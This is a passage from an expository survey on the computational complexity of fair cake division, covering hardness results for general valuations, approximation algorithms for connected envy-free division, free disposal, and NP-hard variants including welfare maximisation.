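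For seven to twelve agents, the binary problem is in PPAD, but whether it is PPAD-complete remains open.

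## Valuations under which more cake can be worse

With monotone valuations, finding a connected ε-envy-free division is easy for up to five agents and hard for seven or more. If extra cake can make a piece worth less, the problem is already hard for three agents.

Suppose the cake is a strip of garden land of length 1, and whoever owns a plot has to look after all of it. Alice can comfortably manage a plot of length up to 0.4, and she values such a plot at its length. Beyond that, any extra land lowers the plot's value by half the added length. A plot of length 0.4 is worth 0.4 to her, one of length 0.8 is worth 0.2, and the whole strip is worth 0.1.

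A general valuation gives every interval a non-negative value that changes continuously as the ends move, and gives an empty piece the value 0. There are no other conditions, so a small piece may be worth more than the whole cake. The papers on general valuations also limit how fast a value can change as an end moves, because otherwise it could change sharply between two points that the mediator has asked about. They count only evaluation queries, since an agent asked to cut at a given value might have many correct answers.

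A connected envy-free division still exists. Simmons's proof uses only each agent's choice of piece, and requires only that nobody has to choose an empty piece. An empty piece is worth 0 and no other piece is worth less, so every agent has a non-empty favourite.

### What the algorithms lose

If Alice shares the strip with someone who has the same tastes, a cut at 0.5 gives each of them a plot worth 0.35. A cut at 0.2 also gives them equal value, because plots of length 0.2 and 0.8 are both worth 0.2. Hollender and Rubinstein prove in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents* that if a larger piece is always worth strictly more, there is exactly one way to cut the cake into n pieces of equal value, which binary search can find.

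With two agents, binary search works even if an agent values the two pieces equally at more than one cut point. As the cut moves from 0 to 1, the agent's value for the left piece minus their value for the right piece goes from negative to positive. The search finds a point where this difference is nearly zero, and any such point will do.

With three agents, the mediator searches a triangle of possible divisions. The efficient algorithm of Deng, Qi and Saberi repeatedly halves this triangle, and each time the mediator has to find the agents' favourite pieces along the dividing line. On this line, one cut stays fixed while the other moves. If the left cut is fixed and the other moves to the right, the left piece stays the same, the middle piece grows and the right piece shrinks. A monotone agent's favourite therefore changes at most twice, from right to left to middle, and the mediator finds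 both changes by binary search. Without monotonicity, her favourite can change any number of times, and he has to check the whole line.

The methods for four and five agents fail for similar reasons. The four-agent method relies on there being only one way to make certain pieces worth exactly α to Alice. Mackenzie and Suzuki's five-agent method relies on preferences between two pieces switching at most once along each row of its grid.

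### Preferences over whole divisions

*On the Complexity of Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Deng, Qi and Saberi, 2009), a preprint of their 2012 paper, gave the first hardness proof. It let an agent's preference for a piece depend on how the rest of the cake is divided, which general valuations do not allow. For example, she might want the left plot only if the plot next to it is small.

The proof starts from the PPAD-complete problem of finding where three colours meet on a grid, which Mackenzie and Suzuki later used for thirteen agents. Each grid point stands for a pair of cuts, and all three agents choose the piece whose number matches the point's colour. An approximately envy-free division requires three neighbouring pairs of cuts at which the agents choose three different pieces, so finding such a division also finds a place where all three colours meet. The proof colours the rest of the triangle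 so that nobody chooses an empty piece, and this adds no other place where all three colours meet.

If the mediator can only ask about preferences, it needs on the order of $(K/\varepsilon)^{n-2}$ queries for n agents, where K limits how fast the values change. With K = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is about a thousand queries for three agents and a million for four, up to constant factors. The mediator can achieve this bound by repeatedly halving the space of divisions and checking only the dividing walls, which have one dimension fewer. Checking every division on a grid would take about $(K/\varepsilon)^{n-1}$ queries.

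Two agents can easily be made free of envy, because they can cut and choose while everyone else gets nothing. Gao, Roghani and colleagues (2024), in *Hardness of Approximate Sperner and Applications to Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, prove that for any fixed number of agents it is PPAD-complete to find a division in which three of them are free of envy, up to ε. This is true even if all the agents have the same preferences and each may receive several pieces, as long as the total number of cuts is fixed.

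The proof concerns Sperner's lemma, which in D dimensions guarantees a small cell with all D + 1 colours. Binary search between two corners of the large simplex easily finds a cell with two colours, but Gao and colleagues show that finding one with three colours is PPAD-complete, however large D is. They begin with a line that is blue on the left and red on the right, and extend it to a triangle in which three colours are hard to find together. For every further dimension, they add a new colour and paste a tiny copy of the hard triangle wherever two of the old colours meet. Finding three colours together then solves one of the copies.

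Empty pieces complicate the construction. Cuts at 0 and 1/3 produce the same two non-empty pieces as two cuts at 1/3, so the agents' preferences must be the same in both cases. But the copies near different faces of the simplex have different sizes, so the proof has to blend them near the boundary.

The limit on cuts is necessary. With enough cuts, the mediator could cut the cake into tiny pieces and hand them out at random, and hardly anyone would feel much envy. The result contrasts with the protocols for additive valuations, which remove all envy with a bounded number of queries when agents may receive many pieces. Gao and colleagues conclude that a faster method can't rely on the topology of the problem alone, and the n³ protocol does depend throughout on adding the values of pieces.

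### Four agents with one valuation

Encoding a hard problem in the cake is more difficult when a piece's value depends only on its own two ends. A division among four agents has cuts ℓ, m and r. The value of the first piece depends only on ℓ and that of the last only on r, so neither can encode a two-dimensional problem. The two middle pieces can, because each lies between two cuts.

Hollender and Rubinstein use this to prove that finding a connected ε-envy-free division is PPAD-complete for four agents with the same general valuation, and that it takes a number of queries that grows like a power of 1/ε. In their construction, the cuts must lie near 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Leaving out some small corrections, the first and last pieces are worth their lengths there, and the middle ones are worth

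$$v(\ell,m)=\ell+\gamma\,A(\ell,m),\qquad v(m,r)=(1-r)+\gamma\,B(1-r,m),$$

where γ is tiny and A and B are labels that equal +1 or −1 at every grid point of a picture. This valuation is far from monotone. The piece from 0.2 to 0.5 is worth about 0.2, and the shorter piece from 0.3 to 0.5 is worth about 0.3.

Since the agents are identical, all four pieces must have nearly equal values. So ℓ must be close to 1 − r, and both labels must average to about zero around the point (ℓ, m). The picture shows the lines of an End-of-Line problem as paths. Each path has a core labelled (−1, +1), and the background is labelled (+1, −1). A border labelled (+1, +1) runs along one side of the core and a border labelled (−1, −1) along the other. Only one label changes at each of these boundaries, so the other can't average to zero there. The core touches the background only where a path starts or stops. Both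 labels change there, so an envy-free division reveals the end of a line.

The result extends to any larger number of agents. Hollender and Rubinstein compress the cake for n agents into the left half of a new cake. A piece gains value from the right half only if it contains more than two thirds of that half, which at most one piece can do. An added agent who values only the right half gets the rightmost piece, and the other n agents divide the left half.

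### Counting messages instead of queries

A query lower bound applies only to the kinds of question that the model allows, and a mediator might do better with other questions. Communication complexity removes this restriction. Each agent knows only her own valuation, and the agents may send each other any messages they like. The measure is the total number of bits sent, and computation is not counted. The cheating procedure described by Woeginger and Sgall, which packs many cut positions into one real number, has no advantage here because each extra digit adds to the number of bits sent.

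Any protocol that uses few queries can be converted into one that uses few bits, because the agents can send rounded answers. A communication lower bound therefore implies a query lower bound, but not the other way round. If all the agents know that they have the same valuation, one of them can compute an envy-free division alone and announce the cuts, even if a mediator would need many queries to find one. Instances with identical agents therefore can't be used to prove a communication lower bound.

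Hollender and Rubinstein proved that for four agents with different general valuations, the number of bits communicated must grow like a power of 1/ε, whereas $O(\log^2(1/\varepsilon))$ bits are enough for four monotone agents. As far as they know, this was the first hardness result for any version of cake cutting in the communication model.

The proof gives each agent a list of arrows between points. An arrow is real if it appears on all four lists, and the agents must find an end of a line made of real arrows. This takes a lot of communication, even if every false arrow is on only one list. Each agent then draws the arrows on her own list as a picture and derives her valuation from it. In most places at least three agents have the same picture, which is enough to make somebody envious unless a real line ends there. Where a false path on one agent's list crosses a real one, her valuation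 includes a small bonus or penalty that rules out accidental envy-free divisions.

### Three agents and the Jordan curve problem

Dividing the cake among three agents takes only two cuts, and only the middle piece depends on both, so the four-agent construction doesn't work. The three-agent case stayed open until June 2026, when Hollender, Maystre and Risse resolved it in *On Cutting Cakes and Crossing Curves*, starting from a different hard problem.

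This is the Jordan curve problem, introduced by Adler, Daskalakis and Demaine in 2016 and also used in Mackenzie and Suzuki's hardness proof for seven agents. Two walkers cross a grid between opposite corners, red upwards from the left and blue downwards. A solution is a pair of times, one for each walker, at which they are at the same point. Circuits describe the routes, and it also counts as a solution to show that a circuit makes its walker jump more than one step, or start or finish in the wrong corner.

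If neither walker has spare steps for detours, red's height only rises and blue's only falls as they move right, so binary search finds the crossing quickly. But on a grid with D points along each side, about √D spare steps are enough to make the problem hard, because a small hard grid can be placed in the middle of a large easy one.

To use this for cake cutting, let the first cut $c_1$ be a time on the red curve R and the second cut $c_2$ a time on the blue curve B. All three agents value the left, middle and right pieces at

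$$R_1(c_1)+R_2(c_1),\qquad R_1(c_1)+B_2(c_2),\qquad B_1(c_2)+B_2(c_2),$$

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the horizontal and vertical coordinates. If the left and middle pieces are worth the same, then $R_2(c_1)=B_2(c_2)$. If the middle and right pieces are worth the same, then $R_1(c_1)=B_1(c_2)$. An envy-free division therefore gives the two times at which the curves meet, and the outer pieces each depend on only one cut, as they must.

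The cake must also have no other envy-free divisions. Hollender, Maystre and Risse start with two straight lines:

$$R(t)=\left(\tfrac12-t,\;2t-\tfrac12\right),\qquad B(t)=\left(\tfrac32-2t,\;t-\tfrac12\right).$$

With these lines, every piece is worth exactly its length, and the lines meet only when the cuts are at 1/3 and 2/3. The proof then replaces the lines near their meeting point with a copy of the difficult curves shrunk to a thousandth of their size. Every piece's value is still within 0.016 of its length, so the cuts must be within 0.023 of 1/3 and 2/3. Cutting the cake into equal thirds leaves envy of at most about 0.004.

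The Jordan curve problem itself is hard because the curves can encode a long line of the kind that defines UEOPL. Red mostly follows a row two thirds of the way up the grid, and blue mostly follows one a third of the way up. Red starts below blue, so it has to pass through blue's row somewhere, and there blue leaves its row and loops around red. Blue's loop has to pass through red's row, where red leaves its row to loop around blue, and so on. Each loop corresponds to one point on the line, and the circuits can draw it by looking up that point's predecessor and successor. At the end of the line, no further loop prevents a crossing, so the curves meet.

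Dividing a cake among three agents with the same general valuation is therefore UEOPL-hard, and the number of queries it needs grows like a power of 1/ε. It is not known whether the problem is PPAD-complete, and Hollender, Maystre and Risse suggest that it might not be complete for any class defined so far. Since the agents are identical, the proof gives no lower bound on communication.

### Whether such valuations matter

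The red and blue curves don't resemble anyone's tastes. A more specific objection is that valuations become monotone if agents may ignore part of what they receive, because each piece is then worth as much as the best interval inside it. Alice, for example, could tend 0.4 of her land and let the rest grow wild. The hardness results are therefore relevant only where an owner must take on everything in her piece, as with land that has compulsory upkeep or working hours that she must staff.

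Still, the results show that an efficient algorithm for three or more agents has to use monotonicity or something like it, although the existence proof doesn't. *The Computational Complexity of the Housing Market* (2024) uses these results to prove that solving a housing market with d agents is PPAD-hard, by turning a cake for d agents into such a market.

The best reply is the seven-agent proof of Mackenzie and Suzuki, which encodes the same kind of crossing curves in additive valuations under which every agent always wants more cake. This table compares running times for a fixed number of agents, with valuations written as circuits and ε in binary:

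| Agents | Monotone valuations | General valuations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 3 | polynomial time | UEOPL-hard |
| 4 or 5 | polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
| 6 | unknown | PPAD-complete |
| 7 to 12 | UEOPL-hard | PPAD-complete |
| 13 or more | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

Requiring agents to have ordinary tastes thus delays the first hardness result from three agents to seven, and PPAD-completeness from four to thirteen.

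## Approximate connected division for many agents

Kawase and colleagues proved that connected ε-envy-free division is PPAD-complete for additive valuations when the number of agents n can grow and ε shrinks like 1/n⁴. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n therefore probably has to allow more envy than that.

The obstacle is running time rather than the number of queries. Brânzei and Nisan's step-function method needs only O(n/ε) queries, but it then searches through exponentially many divisions. Even and Paz's proportional method is fast, but it hardly limits envy. An agent who values her own piece at exactly 1/n may value another piece at 1 − 1/n, so with 100 agents her envy can reach 0.98.

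### Stopping the knife at a third

Goldberg, Hollender and Suksompong give a simple algorithm in *Contiguous Cake Cutting* that keeps everyone's envy to 1/3 or less. It resembles Banach and Knaster's method, with a target of 1/3 instead of 1/n:

1. The mediator asks each remaining agent to mark where a piece starting at the left end of the remaining cake would be worth 1/3 of the whole cake to her. Agents who value all of the remaining cake at less than 1/3 make no mark.
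2. The agent with the leftmost mark takes the cake up to her mark and leaves.
3. The mediator repeats this until nobody is left or no remaining agent can make a mark.
4. If some agents are left, one of them gets the rest of the cake and the others get nothing. If nobody is left, the last agent to leave gets the rest, which borders on her piece.

An agent who left with a piece has at least 1/3, so she values any other piece at 2/3 or less, and her envy is at most 1/3. An agent who never made the leftmost mark values each piece taken in step 2 at 1/3 or less, because otherwise her mark would have come first. If one of these agents gets the rest of the cake in step 4, the others value it at less than 1/3, since they could no longer make a mark. If the last agent to leave gets it, everyone already has at least 1/3, so envy is still at most 1/3. The algorithm makes O(n²) queries and runs in O(n²)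 time.

On the example cake, Alice gets the piece up to 0.208, Bob gets the next piece up to 0.448, and Carol gets the next up to 0.781. Dan, the only agent left, marks 0.920, takes the piece up to that point, and then also gets the rest of the cake. Only Bob is envious, since he values his own piece at 33.3 percent and Carol's at 49.6 percent.

With a target of t, an agent who got a piece may envy someone by up to 1 − 2t, and an agent who got none may envy someone by up to t. A target of 1/3 makes these limits equal, which minimizes the larger one.

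The guarantee is weak when there are many agents. If 100 agents all value the cake uniformly, three get a third each and the other 97 get nothing, although giving each agent an equal length would leave no envy.

### From a third to a quarter

An agent who values her piece at 1/4 of the cake can envy someone by 1/2, but only if one other piece contains all the rest, which can't happen if her own piece lies in the middle. In *Approximation Algorithms for Envy-Free Cake Division with Connected Pieces*, Barman and Kulkarni (2022) call an interval bifurcating for an agent if she values it at 1/4 or more and values the cake on each side of it at 1/2 or less. Any other connected piece lies on one side of the interval, so an agent who receives a bifurcating interval envies anyone else by at most 1/4, however the mediator divides the rest. For Carol, the interval from 0.4 to 0.65 is bifurcating, but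 the first quarter isn't.

The algorithm treats a bifurcating interval as if it were worth the whole cake to the agent. It runs in three stages with a small step size of δ/n.

In the first stage, agents start with empty pieces and repeatedly swap them for more valuable ones. Whenever some agents value an unassigned interval at least δ/n more than their own pieces, the mediator asks each of them to mark the point where the part of the interval to its left is worth δ/n more than her piece. The agent with the leftmost mark takes the part to the left of it and returns her old piece. Each trade raises one agent's value by δ/n, so there are at most n²/δ trades.

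When the trading stops, the n pieces can leave as many as n + 1 gaps. If there are n + 1, the second stage closes one. The mediator exchanges pieces along cycles of envy until there is an agent whom nobody envies, then extends her piece to the right by a strip worth at most δ/n to anyone. He repeats this until there are at most n gaps. In the last stage, he joins each gap to a neighbouring piece, giving no piece more than one gap.

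An agent without a bifurcating interval values every other agent's interval and every gap at most δ/n more than her own interval. Each final piece consists of one interval and at most one gap, so she values it at no more than about twice her own interval. If her own piece is worth less than 1/4 to her, her envy is less than about 1/4.

The remaining case is an agent whose piece is worth 1/4 or more to her but isn't bifurcating. We ignore the small errors and suppose that she envies someone by more than 1/4. She then values that person's piece at more than half of the cake. Neither of its two parts is worth more to her than her own piece, so each part must be worth more than 1/4. The cake on her side of the nearer part is worth less than half, because the envied piece alone is worth more than half. The cake on the far side is also worth less than half, because her own piece and the nearer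 part together are worth more than half. The nearer part is therefore bifurcating for her, which is impossible, because she would have taken it before the trading stopped if it was a gap, and her mark would have come first if it was someone's interval.

With the errors included, no agent's envy exceeds 1/4 + 2δ/n. For ten agents and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.26, and each of the first two stages takes at most 2,000 steps.

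Goldberg, Hollender and Suksompong had already reached exactly 1/4 for agents who each want a single interval and value it uniformly. Their algorithm serves the agents in order of interval length, shortest first. If a piece that is worth 1/4 to the agent and contains the midpoint of her interval is still available, the algorithm gives her such a piece, which is therefore bifurcating.

For general additive valuations, 1/4 is still the best known guarantee. In November 2026, Mackenzie and Suzuki cited Barman and Kulkarni's result as the latest improvement.

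### Differences and ratios

Envy can also be measured as a ratio. A division has multiplicative envy of at most k if no agent values another's piece at more than k times her own. Larger additive envy does not always mean a larger ratio. An agent who values her own piece at 1/4 and another at 3/4 has additive envy of 1/2 and a ratio of 3. The 97 agents with nothing in the example above have additive envy of 1/3, but their ratio is infinite.

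A bound on the ratio does give some bound on additive envy. If an agent values her own piece at x and another at kx, the two together are worth at most 1, so x is at most 1/(k + 1) and her envy is at most

$$\frac{k-1}{k+1}.$$

This is 1/2 for k = 3 and 1/3 for k = 2. *Fair and Efficient Cake Division with Connected Pieces* (2019) proves a ratio just above 3 for step functions, using an earlier form of the trading stage. Barman and Kulkarni cite the same work for a ratio just above 2, which alone allows additive envy of about 1/3. Their algorithm keeps that ratio and lowers the additive envy to about 1/4. If the mediator skipped the second stage, one agent might have to absorb two gaps, and the ratio could rise to 3.

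The ratio matters more as the number of agents grows. With 100 agents, a ratio of about 2 guarantees each agent at least about half a percent of the cake, which is half of a fair share, while an additive bound of 1/4 doesn't guarantee an agent any cake.

### Valuations that allow any precision

For some kinds of valuations, the mediator can get the envy well below 1/4. Barman and Kulkarni show that he can reach an envy of ε if the agents have at most εn − 1 different valuations. He cuts the cake into cells worth at most ε to everyone, as he does for arbitrary pieces. Agents with the same valuation make the same marks, so there are at most n cells, and the agents take one each until none are left. With 1,000 agents, nine different valuations and ε = 0.01, there are at most 892 cells, so at least 108 agents get nothing.

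This guarantee is weak. The condition requires ε to be at least 2/n, or two fair shares, and the envy is small only because all the pieces are. Barman and Kulkarni also show that having few distinct valuations doesn't help when envy is measured as a ratio. They extend any cake with a new stretch and add many identical agents, who are the only ones to value it. The enlarged group has few distinct valuations for its size, but any division that gives everyone something of value must also solve the original problem.

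The problem also becomes easier when no density exceeds some bound M. If there are at least M/ε agents, cutting the cake into n equal lengths leaves every agent within ε of her favourite piece, because no piece is worth more than ε to anyone. With fewer agents, Kawase and colleagues try all divisions whose cuts lie on a grid with about 4M/ε steps, and test whether the pieces can be assigned so that every agent is within ε of her favourite. The running time is polynomial in the input length for any fixed M and ε, but grows exponentially with M/ε. With M = 2 and ε = 0.01, equal lengths are enough for 200 or more agents. For fewer agents, the grid has 800 steps and the bound on the number of divisions is more than 2⁸⁰⁰.

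This scheme covers the two-height densities used in the PPAD-completeness proof, because their heights are λ and 2λ with λ below 1. Dividing these cakes is easy for a fixed ε and hard when ε is of order n⁻⁴. Cutting such a cake into n pieces of equal length leaves envy of at most about 1/n, and the complexity for ε between n⁻⁴ and 1/n is open.

Barman and Rathi (2020), in *Fair Cake Division Under Monotone Likelihood Ratios*, found a class of valuations that allows much higher precision. The agents must have an order in which, for any two of them, the ratio of the later agent's density to the earlier agent's never falls from left to right. Alice, Carol and Dan satisfy this in that order. Bob can't be placed anywhere in the order, because the ratio of his density to Alice's rises from 0.25 to 2 and then falls to 0.5.

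The mediator looks for cuts at which the first agent is indifferent between the first and second pieces, the second agent between the second and third, and so on. Barman and Rathi call the result a ripple division. The moving-knife cuts for Alice, Carol and Dan are an example, because they leave Alice indifferent between the left and middle pieces and Carol between the middle and right.

Each agent gets the piece with her own number. If an agent is indifferent between two neighbouring pieces, every later agent weakly prefers the right one and every earlier agent weakly prefers the left one. So for each agent, the pieces never get worse from the left end to her own piece and never get better after it, which means nobody is envious.

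The first cut and the indifferences determine all the other cuts, so the mediator only needs a binary search for the first cut. The running time is polynomial in n, log(1/ε) and the logarithm of a bound on how sharply the answers to queries can change. The class includes all linear densities, but not piecewise linear densities in general. It also includes bell curves of equal width with different centres, which would suit farmers who each have a favourite spot and value land less the further it is from there.

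### A small constant ε

For general additive valuations and a fixed ε of 1/4 or less, no polynomial-time algorithm or proof of hardness is known. Kawase and colleagues list this as an open problem.

The easy cases limit what a hardness proof could look like. It can't rely on the number of queries, because O(n/ε) queries are enough. Its instances must have densities whose peaks grow without limit as the number of agents grows, and at least about εn different valuations. The PPAD-completeness proof uses almost uniform densities, so adjusting its constants isn't enough to adapt it.

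It is still plausible that approximate connected division is hard at constant precision. Consensus halving means splitting a cake into two parts that all agents value equally, using few cuts. Kawase and colleagues cite a proof that, even with a constant permitted error, this problem is hard for its own complexity class, PPA, which contains PPAD.

### Leaving some cake over

Another way to avoid envy entirely is to throw away some of the cake, which economists call free disposal. Stromquist's impossibility theorem assumes that the whole cake is handed out, and *Waste Makes Haste* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann, 2015) drops that assumption. One of its examples is a parent who eats the cherry that the children are fighting over and divides the rest. Discarding everything would also leave no envy, so the protocols must guarantee each agent some share of the cake's value.

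Trimming alone doesn't ensure this. Suppose agent 1 cuts the cake into thirds, and agents 2 and 3 want only the last third. Whichever of them doesn't get it will envy the other for any valuable part that remains, so the mediator has to trim it to nothing. The pieces therefore have to be chosen based on everyone's values.

The table lists the share of the cake each agent is guaranteed when pieces are connected and no agent envies another. An agent who gets only this share values every other piece at no more than her own, which sets a minimum on how much of the cake she considers wasted.

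| Protocol | Agents | Guaranteed share | Queries | Minimum waste for an agent with just that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segal-Halevi and colleagues | 3 | 1/3 | 54 | none |
| Segal-Halevi and colleagues | 4 | 1/7 | 65 | 43 percent |
| Segal-Halevi and colleagues | n | 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ | O(n2ⁿ) | 98 percent for n = 10 |
| Aziz and Mackenzie | n | 1/(3n) | n³(n²)ⁿ | 67 percent |

With three agents, each can still be guaranteed a full proportional share of 1/3. With five or more, Aziz and Mackenzie's protocol guarantees each agent a larger share than the general protocol of Segal-Halevi and colleagues, but its query bound is far larger. For ten agents, Aziz and Mackenzie's protocol guarantees a share of 1/30 with a bound of 10²³ queries, while the general protocol guarantees 1/512 with a bound on the order of 10,000.

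Aziz and Mackenzie's bound is exponential because of their trimming subroutine, SubCore. Aziz's trimming method uses O(n⁵ log n) queries and also gives each agent the end part of a different piece. If it can replace SubCore here, polynomially many queries would be enough to give everyone a connected piece worth 1/(3n) without envy.

With arbitrary pieces, free disposal no longer has this advantage. Segal-Halevi and colleagues could give every agent a share as close to 1/n as desired by repeating their protocol on the leftovers, but the number of queries grows like n4ⁿ. Ye's protocol now divides the whole cake without envy in O(n³) queries. Discarding some cake can still raise the total value that agents get from an envy-free division, a result that Segal-Halevi and colleagues attribute to Arzi and others (2011).

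## Extra conditions that make the problem NP-hard

A connected envy-free division always exists, so Kawase and colleagues' hardness result for finding one is PPAD-completeness, not NP-hardness. With a single extra condition, an envy-free division may not exist. Suppose Alice and Dan share the example cake without Bob and Carol. Alice values the cake to the left of 0.375 at half of the total, and Dan values the cake to the left of 0.792 at half. If Alice gets the left piece, any cut between these two points is envy-free. If Dan has to get the left piece, he needs a cut at 0.792 or further right and Alice needs one at 0.375 or further left, so no envy-free division exists. Requiring the cut to be at 0.9 also rules out an envy-free division, because both of them would want the left piece.

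With an extra condition, the mediator has to determine whether a valid division exists. The argument that made NP-hardness unlikely for plain envy-free division no longer applies, because a cake constructed from an unsolvable puzzle may have no division that meets the condition.

### A fixed order, a fixed cut or a fixed place

Goldberg, Hollender and Suksompong prove in *Contiguous Cake Cutting* that it is NP-hard to answer any of these questions about connected pieces:

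- Is there an envy-free division in which a particular agent gets the leftmost piece?
- Is there one in which the agents get their pieces in a given order from left to right?
- Is there one with a cut at a given point?

The order of people's pieces along the cake might reflect seniority, and a road across a piece of land might dictate where a cut goes. Deciding whether an envy-free division can meet such a condition is NP-hard, even if all densities are piecewise uniform and envy of up to 1 percent of the cake is allowed.

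The hardness requires a growing number of agents. If the number is fixed and the densities are step functions, the mediator can add the condition to the linear programs of Alijani and colleagues. The problem is also easy if the condition fixes all n − 1 cuts, because the pieces are then known and the mediator only has to match each agent with one of her favourites.

Finding a proportional division is also easy when the order of the agents is fixed. The mediator goes through the agents in that order and gives each the shortest next piece that she values at 1/n. If the cake runs out before every agent has a piece, no proportional division in that order exists. This method fails for envy-freeness because whether an agent is envious also depends on the pieces further along the cake.

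### From a logical formula to a cake

The proof translates a problem called 3-SAT into a cake. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z". Each clause has three literals, which are variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true literal.

Each clause gets its own stretch of cake and three agents, one for each literal. The blocks they want follow the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 along the stretch, and each block is worth 0.24 to the agent who wants it. If exactly two cuts fall inside the stretch and the three agents get the resulting parts, at least one agent gets 0.24 or less from it, because getting more takes over a third of the stretch and they can't all have that much. Goldberg, Hollender and Suksompong call such an agent sad.

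Each of these agents also wants a fourth block, worth 0.28, in a stretch belonging to her literal's variable. If that block stays whole, a sad agent envies whoever gets it, so a cut has to go through it. The stretch for x has two places in the middle, one for the fourth blocks of all agents with the literal "x" and the other for those of agents with "not x". Suppose only one cut falls inside this stretch. It can't go through both places, so agents with opposite literals can't both be sad. Setting the literals of all the sad agents to true is therefore consistent, and it satisfies every clause.

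Conversely, if some truth assignment satisfies the formula, the mediator picks a true literal in each clause and makes that literal's agent the sad one. She gets one of her small blocks, worth 0.24, and the other two agents in her clause each get one of her remaining small blocks. A cut splits her large block into two parts worth 0.14 each, so she envies nobody.

The proof still has to keep surplus cuts out of these stretches. A formula with m clauses and n variables produces a cake for 4m + 3n + 1 agents, which is divided with 4m + 3n cuts. The clauses and variables need only 2m + n of them. If the remaining 2m + 2n cuts could fall anywhere, they could remove the envy without satisfying the formula. The single clause above gives 14 agents and 13 cuts, eight of them surplus.

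The proof puts spacers between the stretches to absorb these cuts. One agent wants a block worth 1/7 at the left end of the cake and three blocks further right, each worth 2/7. A second agent wants only the cake just after that first block. If the first agent must take the leftmost piece, she can't go past the second agent's cake without taking all of it, so she gets at most 1/7. Each of her larger blocks must then be cut, and two of them lie in the next spacer. The piece between those two cuts must go to a third agent, who gets at most 0.2 from it and wants two blocks in the following spacer, each worth 0.4. Each spacer thus forces two cuts in the next.

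A fixed order sets off the same chain reaction. So does a fixed cut at the end of the first block, because only the first agent wants anything to the left of that cut.

For indivisible goods in a row, the problem can be NP-hard without any extra condition if several agents want the same good. *Contiguous Cake Cutting* shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a connected envy-free or proportional allocation exists, even if every agent wants the same number of goods and values each of them equally. Deciding whether such a proportional allocation exists is also NP-hard if each agent wants a single unbroken run of goods. If these runs also have equal lengths, the problem becomes scheduling jobs of equal duration, which can be solved in polynomial time.

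### The best envy-free division with arbitrary pieces

Another possible condition is that the division be the best fair one. The usual measure is total welfare, the sum of the agents' values for their own pieces. Unlike envy-freeness, total welfare depends on the convention that the whole cake is worth 1 to everyone, because it adds different agents' values together.

When pieces can be arbitrary and the agents' valuations are given explicitly as step functions, maximising welfare alone is easy, since the mediator can give each segment to the agent who values it most. On the example cake, Alice gets the first quarter, Bob the next two and Dan the last. Carol gets nothing, and the total welfare is 40 + 80 + 60 = 180 percent.

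Cohler, Lai and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, find the envy-free division with the highest total. Let $x_{iI}$ be the fraction of segment I that agent i receives. The mediator solves this linear program:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad &\sum_i\sum_I x_{iI}\,v_i(I)\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\sum_i x_{iI}\le 1 &&\text{for every segment } I,\\ &\sum_I x_{iI}\,v_i(I)\ \ge\ \sum_I x_{jI}\,v_i(I) &&\text{for all agents } i,j,\\ &x_{iI}\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

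The first condition ensures that the agents' shares of a segment add up to no more than the whole, and the second rules out envy. The value of part of a segment is proportional to its length, so only the fractions matter, and the program has polynomial size. On the example cake, the best total is 165 percent, which the agents already get by taking the quarters in order from left to right.

A case with two agents shows what the program does. Suppose that Alice shares the cake with Erin, who values the quarters at 10, 25, 30 and 35 percent. Alice values them at 40, 20, 20 and 20. If Alice gets the fractions $x_1,\dots,x_4$ of the quarters and Erin gets the rest, the total in percent is

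$$100+30x_1-5x_2-10x_3-15x_4 .$$

Without the envy condition, Alice would get only the first quarter, and the total would be 130. But she would then have 40 percent and envy Erin, so she needs at least 10 more points. For each point Alice gains, Erin loses 1.25 points in the second quarter, 1.5 in the third and 1.75 in the last. The solution is therefore $x_1=1$, $x_2=1/2$ and $x_3=x_4=0$. Alice has 50 percent, Erin has 77.5, and the total falls only to 127.5.

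For two agents, the same rule works for sloping densities. The mediator first gives each part of the cake to whoever values it more, then transfers the parts with the best exchange rate until nobody is envious. But the best division may require irrational cuts even if the input is rational. Cohler and colleagues therefore allow envy of ε and reach at least the same total as the best division in time polynomial in log(1/ε). They left open the case of more than two agents with sloping densities, apart from a method whose running time grows with the steepness of the densities.

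Aumann, Dombb and Hassidim (2012), in *Computing Socially-Efficient Cake Divisions*, prove that when a mediator can only ask queries, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a total welfare within a factor smaller than n of the best. The adversary again has every agent answer as though she valued the cake uniformly, which gives the mediator's division a total of 1. But nearly all of each agent's value may lie in slivers that nobody else wants, and giving each agent her own slivers would produce a total of nearly n. Any proportional division has a total of at least 1, so it achieves the factor n.

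### Welfare with connected pieces

Aumann, Dombb and Hassidim illustrate the connected version with a town that divides time in its only conference hall among events that each need a single block. They prove that finding the division with the highest total value is NP-hard, even without any fairness requirement and with explicitly given piecewise uniform densities. It is also NP-hard to maximise the smallest value that any agent gets, or even to come within a factor smaller than 2 of the best. A mediator can easily guarantee everyone 1/n, but can't efficiently find out how much more everyone could get.

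With few agents, it is feasible to find a division that makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible. For a target value B, Aumann and colleagues compute, for every group of agents, the leftmost point where the cake to its left can be divided so that each member gets a connected piece worth at least B. They try each member as the one who gets the last piece, which takes one cut query per member if the answer for the smaller group is known. Binary search then finds the largest B that every agent can get. With 20 agents, there are about a million groups, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ left-to-right orders of the agents. On the example cake, the best B is about 37 percent, with cuts at 0.231, 0.476 and 0.846. Bob envies Carol in this division, so maximizing the worst-off agent's value doesn't ensure envy-freeness.

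For many agents, the same authors gave a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees about an eighth of the maximum total welfare. *Fair and Efficient Cake Division with Connected Pieces* raises this to about half by cutting the cake into small cells and treating the agents as jobs that each need one of several time slots. It also shows that, for some constant c > 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor c of the maximum unless P = NP.

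It also considers Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' values, which is zero if anyone gets nothing. Maximising Nash welfare is NP-hard too, but every connected envy-free division achieves at least half the maximum. Total welfare has no such constant-factor guarantee, because requiring a connected envy-free division can lower the best total by a factor of order √n.

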